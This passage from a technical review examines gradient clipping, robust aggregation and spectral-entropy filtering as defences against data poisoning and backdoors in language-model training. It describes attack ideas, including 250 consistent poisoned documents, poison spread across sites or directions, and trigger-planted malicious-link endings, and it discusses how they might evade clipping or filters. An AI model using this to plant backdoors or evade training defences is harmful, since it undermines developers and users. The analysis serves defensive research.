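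A larger batch does not remove this bias, although it reduces the bias from clipping the average. Suppose the gradient in the earlier example belongs to a single sample instead of a batch, so that each sample's gradient is −1 nine times out of ten and 19 the tenth time. Per-example clipping at 1 then moves the parameter the wrong way on average, at any batch size. If the program instead averages 1,000 samples before clipping at 1, the result is about 0.92 on average, close to the correct value of 1, because the rare large gradients have already offset the common small ones.

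No rule that uses only gradients can fully separate poison from rare valid text. Suppose that in each of two data sets, 99 samples out of 100 have a gradient of 0 and one has a gradient of 10. If the unusual samples are valid in the first data set and poison in the second, the correct averages are 0.1 and 0. The gradients are identical, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.05 on one of the two data sets. Karimireddy and colleagues show more generally that no way of combining the gradients can guarantee a squared error below the order of δρ².

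Rules can still differ in how badly they treat rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits, with no attacker, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Rules based on medians reached only 75% accuracy, the two most common digits' share of the data, because they ignored the rest. Centred clipping, which shortens unusual gradients but still counts them, was unaffected by the imbalance.

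### Many small pushes in the same direction

Clipping caps the size of each step, but many steps in the same direction can still add up to a large change. Suppose that 250 updates each contain a bad push of length 1. (Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with 250 documents.) The pushes sum to 250 if they all point the same way, but typically to only √250, or about 16, if their directions are random and independent, because then the squared lengths add up instead. Halving the cap halves both totals, so the consistent pushes still go 16 times as far as the random ones. After 10,000 updates, they would go 100 times as far.

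In practice, pushes do not add up perfectly, because the gradient of planted text shrinks as the model learns to predict that text, and weight decay slowly pulls the weights back. The gradient from clean text also opposes any change that makes the model worse at predicting clean text. Suppose moving a distance x in some direction raises the clean loss by ½μx². The clean gradient, μx, grows until it balances a steady push b at x = b/μ, where the clean loss is b²/(2μ) above its minimum. A lower cap on b shortens this distance but does not make it zero. If μ is small, even a weak push can move the model far. Backdoors probably use such directions, since clean text rarely contains the trigger and so provides little opposing gradient.

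Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this problem goes well beyond clipping. Their theorem covers every rule that does not track which worker sent which gradient. With enough workers, there is always a training problem on which such a rule ends with an excess loss of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

however long training continues. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. The two data sets above show where the formula comes from. Their correct averages differ by about √δ σ, and a steady error b of that size costs b²/(2μ), or δσ²/(2μ).

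The attack behind the theorem hides a small, constant push inside the ordinary variation between gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues tested such attacks on an image classifier trained by 25 workers, and accuracy fell considerably under every robust rule they tried, including centred clipping. They then had each worker average its own gradients over time before sending them. Averaging shrinks the random variation but not the constant push, which makes the push easier to detect. With this addition, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

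The remedy depends on the same workers being bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be bad in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm. Pretraining on web text resembles this harder case, because the seventeenth sequence in one batch is unrelated to the seventeenth in the next. A developer could average gradients by website, but an attacker could spread the poison over many sites. The worst case for pretraining may still be milder than the theorem's, because the theorem assumes attackers can send any gradient they like, while someone who poisons training data has to find text that produces the desired gradient.

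Limiting each step also does not directly limit how much an attacker can change the final model. Once a poisoned update has moved the weights, the clean samples produce different gradients too, and the difference can grow. Sosnin and colleagues address this by analysing the whole training run. Their method computes a region guaranteed to contain every set of parameters an attacker could produce by altering or adding a given number of samples. The region can be larger than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a model that is safe.

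Spectral clipping is vulnerable to the same accumulation because it reduces a spike to the threshold c rather than removing it. The clipped spikes largely cancel if their directions vary at random, but if 250 poisoned batches all have a spike in the same direction, the clipped spikes add up to 250c.

In the earlier example of a signal with 16 singular values of 1 and a spike of 40, 250 such batches would add 10,000 units in the spike's direction without clipping, about 1,000 with norm clipping at 4, and 250 with spectral clipping at 1. Spectral clipping makes the attack 40 times weaker than it would be without clipping, but an attacker could respond by using 40 times as many poisoned batches or by spreading the poison over more directions. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that after spectral clipping at c, a matrix whose smaller dimension is d can still have a Frobenius norm of √d · c. For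 a 3,072 × 768 layer, that is almost 28 times the threshold. A 2,048-token sequence is long enough to produce a gradient with 768 separate directions, but it is unclear whether an attacker could write useful poison whose gradient is spread that evenly.

### Wrong labels and the shape of the loss

In language modelling, the next token serves as the label for the text before it, so planted text amounts to a set of wrong labels. Menon, Rawat and colleagues studied wrong labels in classification in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020) and concluded that clipping parameter gradients does not by itself make even a simple model robust to them.

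Their argument concerns a linear classifier with parameters θ, which scores an input x as θ·x. The label y is 1 or −1, and the margin z = yθ·x is positive when the score agrees with the label. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its gradient has length

‖x‖ / (1 + e^z).

For an example far on the wrong side, z is very negative and the gradient's length is close to ‖x‖, which clipping at τ reduces to τ. Clipping gives the same update as a Huberised loss, which follows the logistic curve up to some point and then continues as a straight line. If the model has learned the right answer for a mislabelled example, that example lies on the straight part. Its gradient has length τ however low a probability the model gives the wrong label, while correctly labelled examples that the model fits well contribute almost nothing.

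The Huberised loss is convex. In 2010, Long and Servedio found data sets on which convex losses fail when some labels are flipped at random. Menon and colleagues build on this result with a data set in which a quarter of the points lie near (1, 0), a quarter near (1/24, 5/24) and half near (1/24, −1/24), counting each point together with its mirror image, which has the opposite label. A vertical boundary classifies every point correctly. When some labels are flipped, a large weight on the first coordinate produces a high loss on the mislabelled points near (1, 0), so training keeps that weight small. The second group then tilts the boundary enough to put the third group, half of the data, on the wrong side.

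*[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy, 2021) repeated the experiments and confirmed the effect. With 20% of labels flipped, the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance, while Menon and colleagues' alternative loss classified every test point correctly.

Menon and colleagues acknowledge some of the proof's limits. The proof describes a worst case for linear models trained on one sample at a time. With a single sample, norm clipping and per-example clipping are the same rule, so the result is more relevant to per-example clipping than to clipping the average of a large batch. The proof also uses a simplified rule that caps the slope of the loss and ignores the length of the input vector. This rule matches norm clipping only if all inputs have the same length. The inputs in the proof's example have different lengths, so the example does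 not show that norm clipping fails at every threshold.

The difference is large in a second test, with 10,000 ordinary points around 1 and −1 and 50 mislabelled outliers around 200 and −200. At θ = 0, each point's gradient is half the point's distance from zero. The ordinary points push θ up with a total of about 5,000, and the outliers push it down with the same total, so θ stays at 0. Capping the slope shrinks both totals equally, so θ still doesn't move. Clipping each full gradient at 1 would cut the outliers' total to 50 and leave the ordinary points with about 4,600. Per-example clipping can therefore protect against outliers with very long gradients, but not against a consistent set of wrong labels with gradients of ordinary length.

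The alternative loss caps a different slope. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. Menon and colleagues cap that slope at τ, with τ above 1:

loss = −log p, if p > 1/τ
loss = −τp + log τ + 1, if p ≤ 1/τ.

This loss never exceeds log τ + 1, which is 3.3 for τ = 10. More importantly, its gradient approaches zero as the probability p that the model gives the label approaches zero. The slope with respect to the label's score is 1 − p for the usual loss and τp(1 − p) for this one in the lower range. With τ = 10 and p = 0.001, the slope falls from about 1 to about 0.01, so a label that the model rates as very unlikely has little effect on the update.

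The same property could stop a language model from learning at all. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens assigns each one a probability of about 1 in 50,000. With τ = 10, every gradient would start at about 0.02% of its usual length. Adam would correct for a uniform reduction, but not for the reduced weight of tokens that still have low probability later in training. A version for pretraining would need a much higher τ or would have to be introduced later in training.

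Mizrahi and colleagues' image experiments suggest the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared the usual loss, the usual loss with global norm clipping at 0.1, and the alternative loss. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | Usual loss | With norm clipping | Alternative loss |
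|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 95.8 | 89.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% of labels corrupted | 44.0 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels | 75.4 | 23.5 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% of labels corrupted | 26.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Clipping helped greatly on the corrupted CIFAR-10 data, where Menon and colleagues had found only a small gain, from 40.6% to 44.2%. On CIFAR-100, the same threshold ruined training even with correct labels. The alternative loss used τ = 2 for CIFAR-10 and τ = 10 for CIFAR-100. Raising τ to 50 on CIFAR-100 brought accuracy with correct labels back to 75.4%, but accuracy with corrupted labels was only 26.9%, no real improvement over the usual loss. Both methods depend heavily on a threshold that Mizrahi and colleagues did not tune for each noise level.

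Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, argue that a fixed threshold cannot suit a whole run, because the gradients of clean and mislabelled samples change as the model learns. They still cap the slope with respect to p, but recompute the cap at every step. They fit two bell curves to the losses, treat the samples in the curve with the higher mean as mislabelled, and choose the cap that keeps their average gradient only slightly above that of the clean samples.

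On CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced at random, this raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.2%. When the chance of a wrong label depended on the image, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 78.3%. That case is closer to poisoning, since an attacker chooses which text to pair with which continuation. But the method assumes that mislabelled samples have higher losses than clean ones, and an attacker can try to write poison that the model can easily predict.

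Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, instead limit the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with image-dependent wrong labels, this raised accuracy from 68.3% to 86.7%, compared with 75.1% for Menon and colleagues' loss. If every score lies between −τ and τ and there are K possible labels, the loss cannot exceed

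log(1 + (K − 1)e^(2τ)).

This bound is much weaker for a large vocabulary. A model with 10 classes needs a τ of about 2.2 to give one label a probability of 90%, and that τ limits the loss to 6.6. A model with 50,000 tokens needs a τ of about 6.5 to do the same, so its loss can reach almost 24, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 20 billion.

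## Measurements of the gradients that bad samples produce

Several research groups have measured the gradients of unusual, low-quality or poisoned text. Text that a model predicts poorly tends to produce gradients concentrated in a few directions, as assumed in the spike model. In one study of backdoor samples, however, the gradients of poisoned samples were spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean samples.

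### Replacing predictable tokens with improbable ones

Yukhimchuk and colleagues motivate spectral clipping with an experiment on a trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They called a token good if the model gave it a probability of about 0.95, and bad if the model gave it about 10⁻⁷. They filled batches of 4, 16 and 64 with good items and then replaced one or four of them with bad ones. For each mixture, they computed the singular values of the gradient of the first of the two matrices in layer 5's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

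When the batch contained only good tokens, all the singular values stayed small. Bad tokens raised the largest ones, while most of the others hardly changed. Yukhimchuk and colleagues plot the spectra and write that the top values "increase significantly", but they don't state the size of the increase at any batch size.

We can roughly estimate how much larger a bad token's error is at the output layer, where backpropagation starts. The error for a token is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the token that actually came next. For a good token that the model gave a probability of 0.95, the error has a length of 0.05 to 0.07. For a bad token given a probability of 10⁻⁷, the length is 1 to 1.41, which is 14 to 28 times as long. The table assumes a ratio of 20 and counts the gradient of one good token as 1. The strongest direction of the good tokens depends on how closely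 their gradients agree, so the table gives both extremes of agreement.

| Batch size | Strength of one bad token | Good tokens, all perpendicular | Good tokens, all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

One bad token stands out in a batch of 4 whether or not the good gradients agree, but in a batch of 64 it stands out only if they disagree. These figures are estimates for the output layer, not measurements of layer 5. Errors pass back through several more layers before they reach layer 5, and those layers can make them larger or smaller.

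The contrast between 0.95 and 10⁻⁷ is also much sharper than that between ordinary and corrupted text in pretraining. A model with a loss of 3 per token gives the correct token a probability of about 5% on (geometric) average. The error at the output for a token with that probability already has a length of at least 0.95, so even a token with a probability of one in ten million has an error at most 1.5 times as long. This error stays bounded even though the loss grows without limit as the probability falls. For a corrupted document to have a very long gradient, the gradients from many of its tokens must point in similar directions, or the layers below must amplify the errors.

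The experiment's design partly explains why so few singular values rose. In the output layer, each predicted token adds a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so four bad tokens can lift at most four singular values above the previous maximum. The limit is looser in layer 5 because a token's error also reaches earlier positions through attention, which combines information from different tokens. A corrupted document in pretraining can fill 2,048 positions, and its gradient could occupy far more directions than the gradient from one or four tokens.

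In this experiment, "bad" means surprising to the model, so a rare surname or a correct telephone number could qualify and a fluent planted sentence might not. Yukhimchuk and colleagues did not train a model on these mixtures, so the experiment does not show that the bad tokens would have done harm or that clipping would have prevented it. They write that every layer of GPT-2 behaved similarly, but the plots in both the main text and the appendix come from layer 5, according to their captions.

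### The noise in ordinary samples

Jiang and colleagues looked for spikes during pretraining. They trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, for 16,000 steps with batches of 256 sequences. They took measurements at the first step and after 5%, 50% and 99% of the run. The measurements cover the token embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, and the attention and feed-forward matrices of the first, seventh and last layers.

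At each stop, they averaged the gradients of 4,096 samples and treated the result as the signal G. They then computed the gradient g of each of 50 single samples and called the difference N = g − G the noise. The largest singular values of the noise often far exceeded the largest singular value of the signal. The rest of the noise was comparatively weak, so the strong noise lay in only a few directions.

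Jiang and colleagues measured the angles between the five strongest directions of the noise and the five strongest of the signal. They calculated the sine of the largest angle and the root mean square of all five sines. Both measures run from 0 for identical directions to 1 for perpendicular ones, and both were consistently close to 1.

This result supports the assumption that spikes and signal hardly overlap, but the distance is a sine, which changes little with the angle when it is near 1. A distance of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees and a squared overlap of almost 10%. Two sets of five random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a squared overlap of only 0.65% and a distance of 0.997.

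The distance also does not rule out a case in which spectral clipping fails. Each singular value has one direction in U and one in V. Spectral clipping separates a signal cleanly from a spike only if their directions differ in both, but Jiang and colleagues report the larger of the two distances. Suppose a signal of strength 1 and a spike of strength 40 have the same direction in U and perpendicular directions in V. The reported distance is then 1, but their sum has rank one, and its only singular value is √(1² + 40²), or about 40. Spectral clipping at 1 therefore divides the entire matrix by about 40, including the signal, exactly as norm clipping would.

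None of the 50 samples was chosen for being bad, so these spikes occur in ordinary text, and a rule that removes them affects ordinary text too. The spikes were measured in single samples, and averaging over a batch weakens them. A spike 40 times as strong as the signal in one sample falls to five times the signal in a batch of 8 and to 0.16 times the signal in a batch of 256, unless other samples have spikes in the same direction. The gradients of the actual training batches of 256 still had a few singular values that were orders of magnitude above the rest. Some of these may be part of the signal, since the decomposition covers only single samples.

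Whether a given kind of text produces a spike can also depend on how the model is set up. Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement on a second 124-million-parameter model trained with muP, a scheme that scales the initial weights and learning rates to the width of each layer. The extreme singular values were less pronounced in this model, and spikes in the noise appeared mostly near the end of training.

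### Poisoned samples with unusually even gradients

The clearest evidence against assuming that poisoned samples produce a spike in gradient size comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller data set. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors into four question-and-answer data sets and examined the gradient of each sample in Llama-2-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. They usually poisoned 10% of the samples. The trigger was a set of rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a film, different words in several parts of the input, or a rewrite of the text in biblical style. Every backdoor was designed to make the model end its answer by inviting the user to click on a malicious link.

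For each sample, Zhao and colleagues took the gradient of the output layer, which converts the model's last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To save time they kept only the first eighth of its rows and columns and computed the 16 largest singular values. They then measured how evenly the strength was distributed. With k singular values, the spectral entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k, where p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ_k).

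It is 0 if a single direction has all the strength and 1 if all k directions are equally strong. Multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change this value, because the p's stay the same.

Here are two gradients of equal length with four singular values each:

| Gradient | Singular values | Length | Spectral entropy | Length after spectral clipping at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 13, 5, 1, 1 | 14 | 0.67 | 8.7 |
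| Even | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 14 | 1 | 14 |

In Llama-2-7B, poisoned samples had higher spectral entropy than clean ones on all four data sets and for all four kinds of trigger. A filter that automatically set its threshold in the gap between the two groups' scores caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of data set and trigger. On three of the data sets, about 5% or fewer of the samples it removed were clean, but on WebQA, where the two groups' scores overlapped, more than 40% were. Six other models with 6 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern on one of the data sets, though the best threshold varied from about 0.7 to 0.8.

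Zhao and colleagues suggest that a clean sample mainly strengthens directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one must preserve the normal answer and also link the trigger to the planted ending, which takes more directions. Answer length is a simpler possible explanation. In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the answer, and each answer token adds a rank-one matrix to the output-layer gradient. The gradient from an eight-token answer therefore has at most eight nonzero singular values, and its spectral entropy cannot exceed log 8 / log 16, or 0.75. The best thresholds on three of the four data sets were close to this value. The planted ending adds about a dozen tokens to every poisoned answer, so it would raise the limit even if the text were harmless. Comparing poisoned answers with clean answers of the same length could distinguish between the two explanations.

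Zhao and colleagues tried to evade the filter by placing harmless sentences before the question and keeping the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the planted ending. The filter still caught every poisoned sample. This would be expected under either explanation, since the planted ending was still there, so the test does not show which one is right. They did not try the harder attack of searching directly for poison with low spectral entropy.

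If answer length is the main cause, the difference may be much smaller in pretraining, where the loss covers every token and a clean sequence of 2,048 tokens has plenty of terms to span 16 directions. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that other kinds of training need further investigation.

### Which gradients spectral clipping would shorten first

The measured shapes suggest that, if a clean and a poisoned gradient have the same length, lowering the spectral clipping threshold will shrink the clean one first, because it has the larger top singular value. In the example above, clipping at 7 removes more than a third of the concentrated gradient's length and leaves the even one unchanged. The effect of clipping on clean and poisoned gradients is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues used spectral entropy to filter data and did not clip any gradients.

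The order can reverse if poisoned gradients are longer, as Hong and colleagues found them to be in their experiments. In the example, the even gradient would have to be 1.9 times as long for its singular values to reach 13. Averaging over a batch also affects the result, because clipping acts on the sum of many gradients. If clean samples share their strongest directions, those directions stay strong after averaging and spectral clipping shortens them. If the directions differ from sample to sample, averaging shrinks them before clipping begins. Poisoned samples that share a planted ending probably have several directions in common, but when these samples are a small part of the batch, those directions may be too weak for clipping to affect.

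In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) studied text classifiers that already contained backdoors and used gradients to measure how strongly the predicted class's score depended on each input token. The trigger had an outsized influence, which they used to find and misspell it before the model gave its final answer. These gradients are taken with respect to the input of a trained model, whereas clipping acts on the weight gradients during training. Once a model has fully learned a backdoor, a poisoned sample probably produces a small weight gradient, because the model already predicts the planted label with confidence.

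Low-quality samples fit the spike model better than these poisoned ones do. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared good and bad examples from data sets used to train models to follow instructions. In one test, they scored samples from the WizardLM data set by how much the instruction helped a model predict the response, and took the 200 best and 200 worst. They measured the gradients these samples produced in the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

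They measure a gradient's size by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and describe its shape by its effective rank. The effective rank is e raised to the power of the spectral entropy, computed from all the singular values and not divided by log k. It can be read as the number of directions that matter in the gradient. The two gradients in the example have effective ranks of 2.5 and 4.

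| Attention matrix | Nuclear norm, worst samples | Nuclear norm, best samples | Effective rank, worst samples | Effective rank, best samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.6 | 1.4 | 12.7 | 131.9 |
| Key | 6.1 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 88.5 |
| Value | 10.9 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 110.9 |
| Output | 8.3 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 165.2 |

The worst samples produced gradients three to five times as large as the best samples did, in roughly a tenth as many directions. Dividing the nuclear norm by the effective rank gives a crude measure of strength per direction, which for the value matrices is about 0.8 for the worst samples and 0.02 for the best. Spectral clipping with a threshold between these values would shrink the worst samples' gradients and leave most of the best samples' gradients unchanged. Three other measures of quality, including a reward model's score and difficulty ratings by GPT-4o, gave the same pattern,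 though with smaller gaps in the nuclear norm.

Answer length may contribute to this pattern too. The highest effective ranks, up to 510, came from difficult mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Gradient size is also uninformative once the data are reasonably clean. On Magpie, a data set that its creators had already filtered, the easiest and hardest instructions produced gradients with almost identical nuclear norms, and only the effective rank differed.

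The four sets of measurements concern different kinds of samples at different stages of training:

| Study | Stage of training | Unusual samples | Matrices | Their gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukhimchuk and colleagues | After pretraining | Tokens the model finds very improbable | Feed-forward, layer 5 | A few strong directions |
| Jiang and colleagues | During pretraining | None; ordinary single samples | Embedding and three layers | A few strong directions in the noise |
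| Zhao and colleagues | Start of fine-tuning | Answers with a planted ending | Mainly the output layer | More even than clean gradients |
| Li and colleagues | Start of fine-tuning | Instructions with low quality scores | Attention, all layers | Larger, with fewer directions |

The choice of matrix cannot fully explain the disagreement between the last two rows, because Zhao and colleagues also found that poisoned samples produced more even gradients in the last layer's attention matrices. The kind of sample is a more likely cause, because a low-quality answer can be short, confused or unrelated to its question, while these poisoned answers were ordinary answers with a fluent sentence added. None of the four studies measured gradients from poisoned documents during pretraining, which is the case that matters most here.

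### Differences between layers

Findings about layers differ depending on whether a study measures the shape of the gradient or its size. Zhao and colleagues calculated spectral entropy for seven kinds of matrix in the first, middle and last of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. The table shows how well spectral entropy separated poisoned from clean samples, as an F1 score in per cent, using the best possible threshold for each matrix. F1 combines the share of poisoned samples caught with the share of removed samples that were poisoned. Since a tenth of the samples were poisoned, a filter that removed everything would score 18.2.

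| Matrix | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 20.1 | 60.4 | 98.9 |
| Attention, key | 20.0 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| Attention, value | 18.5 | 66.8 | 93.2 |
| Attention, output | 25.3 | 82.7 | 99.1 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 53.8 | 92.9 | 99.6 |
| Feed-forward, up | 46.6 | 91.5 | 99.7 |
| Feed-forward, down | 54.3 | 95.4 | 99.9 |

Spectral entropy was almost useless in the first layer's attention matrices. It improved steadily towards the output, and the feed-forward matrices did better than the attention matrices at every depth. The output layer scored 99.9. Zhao and colleagues explain that the attacks change what the model writes, so their effect is most direct near the output. Yukhimchuk and colleagues state that all layers behave alike, which does not fit this pattern, but their improbable tokens are a different kind of disturbance.

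Gradient size seems to be most sensitive to bad samples in the early layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, compared correct answers with irrelevant ones, mainly in Qwen2-1.5B. To make irrelevant answers with detailed reasoning, they split the explanations into sentences and shuffled these across the data set, which left each sentence intact but unrelated to its neighbours. On a set of common-sense questions, the nuclear norms of the gradients for the correct and shuffled versions differed by 41% to 50% on average, depending on the kind of attention matrix, and the differences were largest in the first five layers.

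The difference largely disappeared when the answers contained no reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave each question a wrong final answer taken from another question, the gradients were similar to those for the correct answers. Both were far larger than the gradients for detailed reasoning, and they varied more from layer to layer. They may be larger partly because the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, which gives each token of a short answer more weight. A false fact stated in a few words may therefore produce a gradient no larger than a true one does, in which case norm clipping would not shrink it any more than the true one's.

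Jiang and colleagues found that the spectral norms of both the signal and the noise in gradients fell during training. These norms also varied between layers, which is one argument for giving each layer its own clipping threshold.

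## Training runs that compare clipping rules

Because gradients shrink during training, a fixed clipping threshold that suits the start of a run can be far too high later. Several newer rules adjust the threshold to recent gradients, and their developers have tried them in full training runs. Most of these runs used ordinary web text, but in a few, researchers deliberately corrupted the gradients, the labels or the hardware's arithmetic. Researchers measured stability, loss or accuracy in all the runs, but none planted a behaviour in the training data to test whether the model would learn it.

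### Thresholds that follow the gradient

*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a global threshold of 1. Early in training, when the average gradient norm is about 0.8, this threshold clips an unusual gradient with a norm of 1.2. Later, the average may fall to 0.2. A gradient with a norm of 0.9 is then more than four times the average, but it is not clipped.

Their rule, also called ZClip, judges each gradient against recent ones. It keeps a running average μ of the global norm and a running standard deviation s, with a weight of 0.97 on the past. For a new gradient of length g it computes the z-score

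z = (g − μ) / s.

If z is at most 2.5, the gradient stays as it is. Otherwise ZClip shortens it to

μ + (2.5² / z) · s.

ZClip barely shortens a gradient just over the limit but shrinks an extreme one nearly to the average length. If the mean length is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a gradient of length 0.9 has a z-score of 14, and ZClip shortens it to 0.22. ZClip leaves the first 25 steps unclipped to get starting values for the mean and standard deviation. Z-scores work best when the lengths follow a bell curve. Kumar and colleagues found that they roughly followed one in the middle of training, but that very long gradients were more common near the start.

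ZClip computes its averages from gradient lengths after clipping, as does AdaGC, the per-tensor rule by Wang and colleagues. Yukhimchuk and colleagues instead set layer-wise spectral thresholds from singular values before clipping, using either a running average or the 0.85 quantile of the last 100 steps.

The table shows how one spike of 100 would move each threshold if the normal value were 1. It assumes a weight of 0.9 on the past for the running average, a standard deviation of 0.1 for ZClip, and a weight of 0.99 on the past and a multiplier of 1.04 for AdaGC.

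| Rule | Threshold before the spike | Threshold after it |
|---|---|---|
| Running average of unclipped values | 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.85 quantile of the last 100 values | 1 | 1 |
| AdaGC | 1.04 | 1.0404 |
| ZClip | 1.25 | 1.246 |

The running-average rule still cuts the first spike to 1, because it clips with the threshold from the previous step. But a second spike in the next batch could have a strength of 10.9 after clipping, and the threshold takes 22 clean steps to fall below 2. The quantile threshold holds steady until about 15 of the last 100 steps are bad. ZClip's threshold falls slightly, because ZClip records a value close to the average in place of the spike, which lowers the standard deviation.

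Averaging clipped lengths also makes ZClip and AdaGC slow to adjust to a lasting change in gradient length. Suppose the normal length doubles permanently, perhaps because the developers have changed the mixture of training data. The running average of unclipped values gets within 5% of the new level in 22 steps. AdaGC's average can grow by only 0.04% per step, so AdaGC would keep clipping for about 1,600 steps. With the figures in the table, ZClip's average would never reach the new level. It would stall just below 1.1 because the shortened gradients also shrink ZClip's standard deviation. A gradual change would cause much less trouble.

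### ZClip against a fixed threshold

Kumar and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages, synthetic text and Python code. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They compared ZClip with a fixed global threshold of 1 at seven learning rates, six of which appear here with the final training loss.

| Learning rate | Threshold of 1 | ZClip |
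|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.0007 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

ZClip and the fixed threshold did about equally well at low learning rates. ZClip's main benefit was keeping training stable at a learning rate of 0.003, where the fixed-threshold run diverged. That ZClip run matched the best loss of the fixed-threshold runs in about 35% fewer steps. At 0.005, gradient norms stayed large, both rules clipped continuously, and both runs diverged.

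At a learning rate of 0.001, there were 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with the fixed threshold and none with ZClip. AutoClip, an older rule that sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of all past gradient norms, also had no spikes and ended with a test loss of 2.20, close to ZClip's 2.18. The final test loss was 2.33 with the fixed threshold and 2.90 without clipping. Since two quite different adaptive rules did almost equally well, the z-score probably matters less than having a threshold near the current norm.

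A lower fixed threshold might have closed part of the gap, but Kumar and colleagues compared ZClip only with a threshold of 1. They also did not trace the spikes to particular text. Because the number of failures rose so sharply with the learning rate, the runs provide more evidence about how clipping handles overly large steps than about how it handles bad samples.

### CAST and nine other rules on one large model

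In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan ran a broader comparison of ten rules. They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. It had 19.08 billion parameters, about 650 million of them active for each token, not counting the embeddings. They trained it once with each rule, for 5,000 steps on batches of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 84 billion tokens per run.

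Their own rule, CAST, combines the soft spectral clipping of Jiang and colleagues with two kinds of history. The first is v, AdamW's running average of squared gradients from the previous step. For each matrix, CAST takes the average of v over every row (rᵢ), over every column (cⱼ) and over the whole matrix (b). It then divides each gradient entry by

Sᵢⱼ = √(rᵢ cⱼ / b),

so that an entry counts as large only in comparison with what is usual for its row and column. Next it applies soft spectral clipping with a threshold of 1.3h, where h is a running average of the largest singular value after clipping. Finally it multiplies the entries by S again, passes the result to AdamW and updates h with a weight of 0.05 on the newest value. One spike of any size can raise the threshold by at most 1.5%.

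CAST clips routinely, not only in rare emergencies. In the last 200 steps of the run, it clipped an average of 88% of the eligible matrices at each step. The soft curve reduces every singular value somewhat, and those reduced values set the next threshold. If a matrix's largest singular value stayed constant and the curve acted at every step, the threshold would settle at 83% of that value and the clipped value at 64%.

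The next table gives the average loss on 20 validation sets and two measures of the raw gradient after learning-rate warmup. A relative spike is a step whose global norm is more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps.

| Rule | What it does | Validation loss | Relative spikes | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Spectral clipping, adaptive threshold | 1.874 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AGC | Limits gradients relative to the size of the weights | 1.886 | 52 | 3.9 |
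| Soft spectral clipping | Fixed threshold of 0.1 | 1.886 | 22 | 1.2 |
| AdaGC | Per-tensor norm clipping, adaptive threshold | 1.887 | 6 | 1.1 |
| ZClip | Global norm clipping, adaptive threshold | 1.894 | 75 | 919 |
| Soft spectral clipping | Threshold falling from 10 to 0.1 | 1.895 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Global norm clipping | Fixed threshold of 1 | 1.896 | 38 | 15 |
| ClipByValue | Limits each entry to between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1.902 | 58 | 5.0 |
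| GradientStabilizer | Resets the global norm from running averages | 1.903 | 31 | 4.2 |
| GradPower | Global norm clipping, then raises entries to the power 1.2 | 1.914 | 422 | 4.9 |

CAST's loss was 0.022 lower than that of global norm clipping, so its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was about 2% lower. Each rule was run once, so it is unclear how much of the gaps would remain with a different random seed, especially among the three rules with losses near 1.886. CAST also reached AdaGC's final training loss in 7.2% fewer steps, though each step took about 2% longer than with plain soft spectral clipping.

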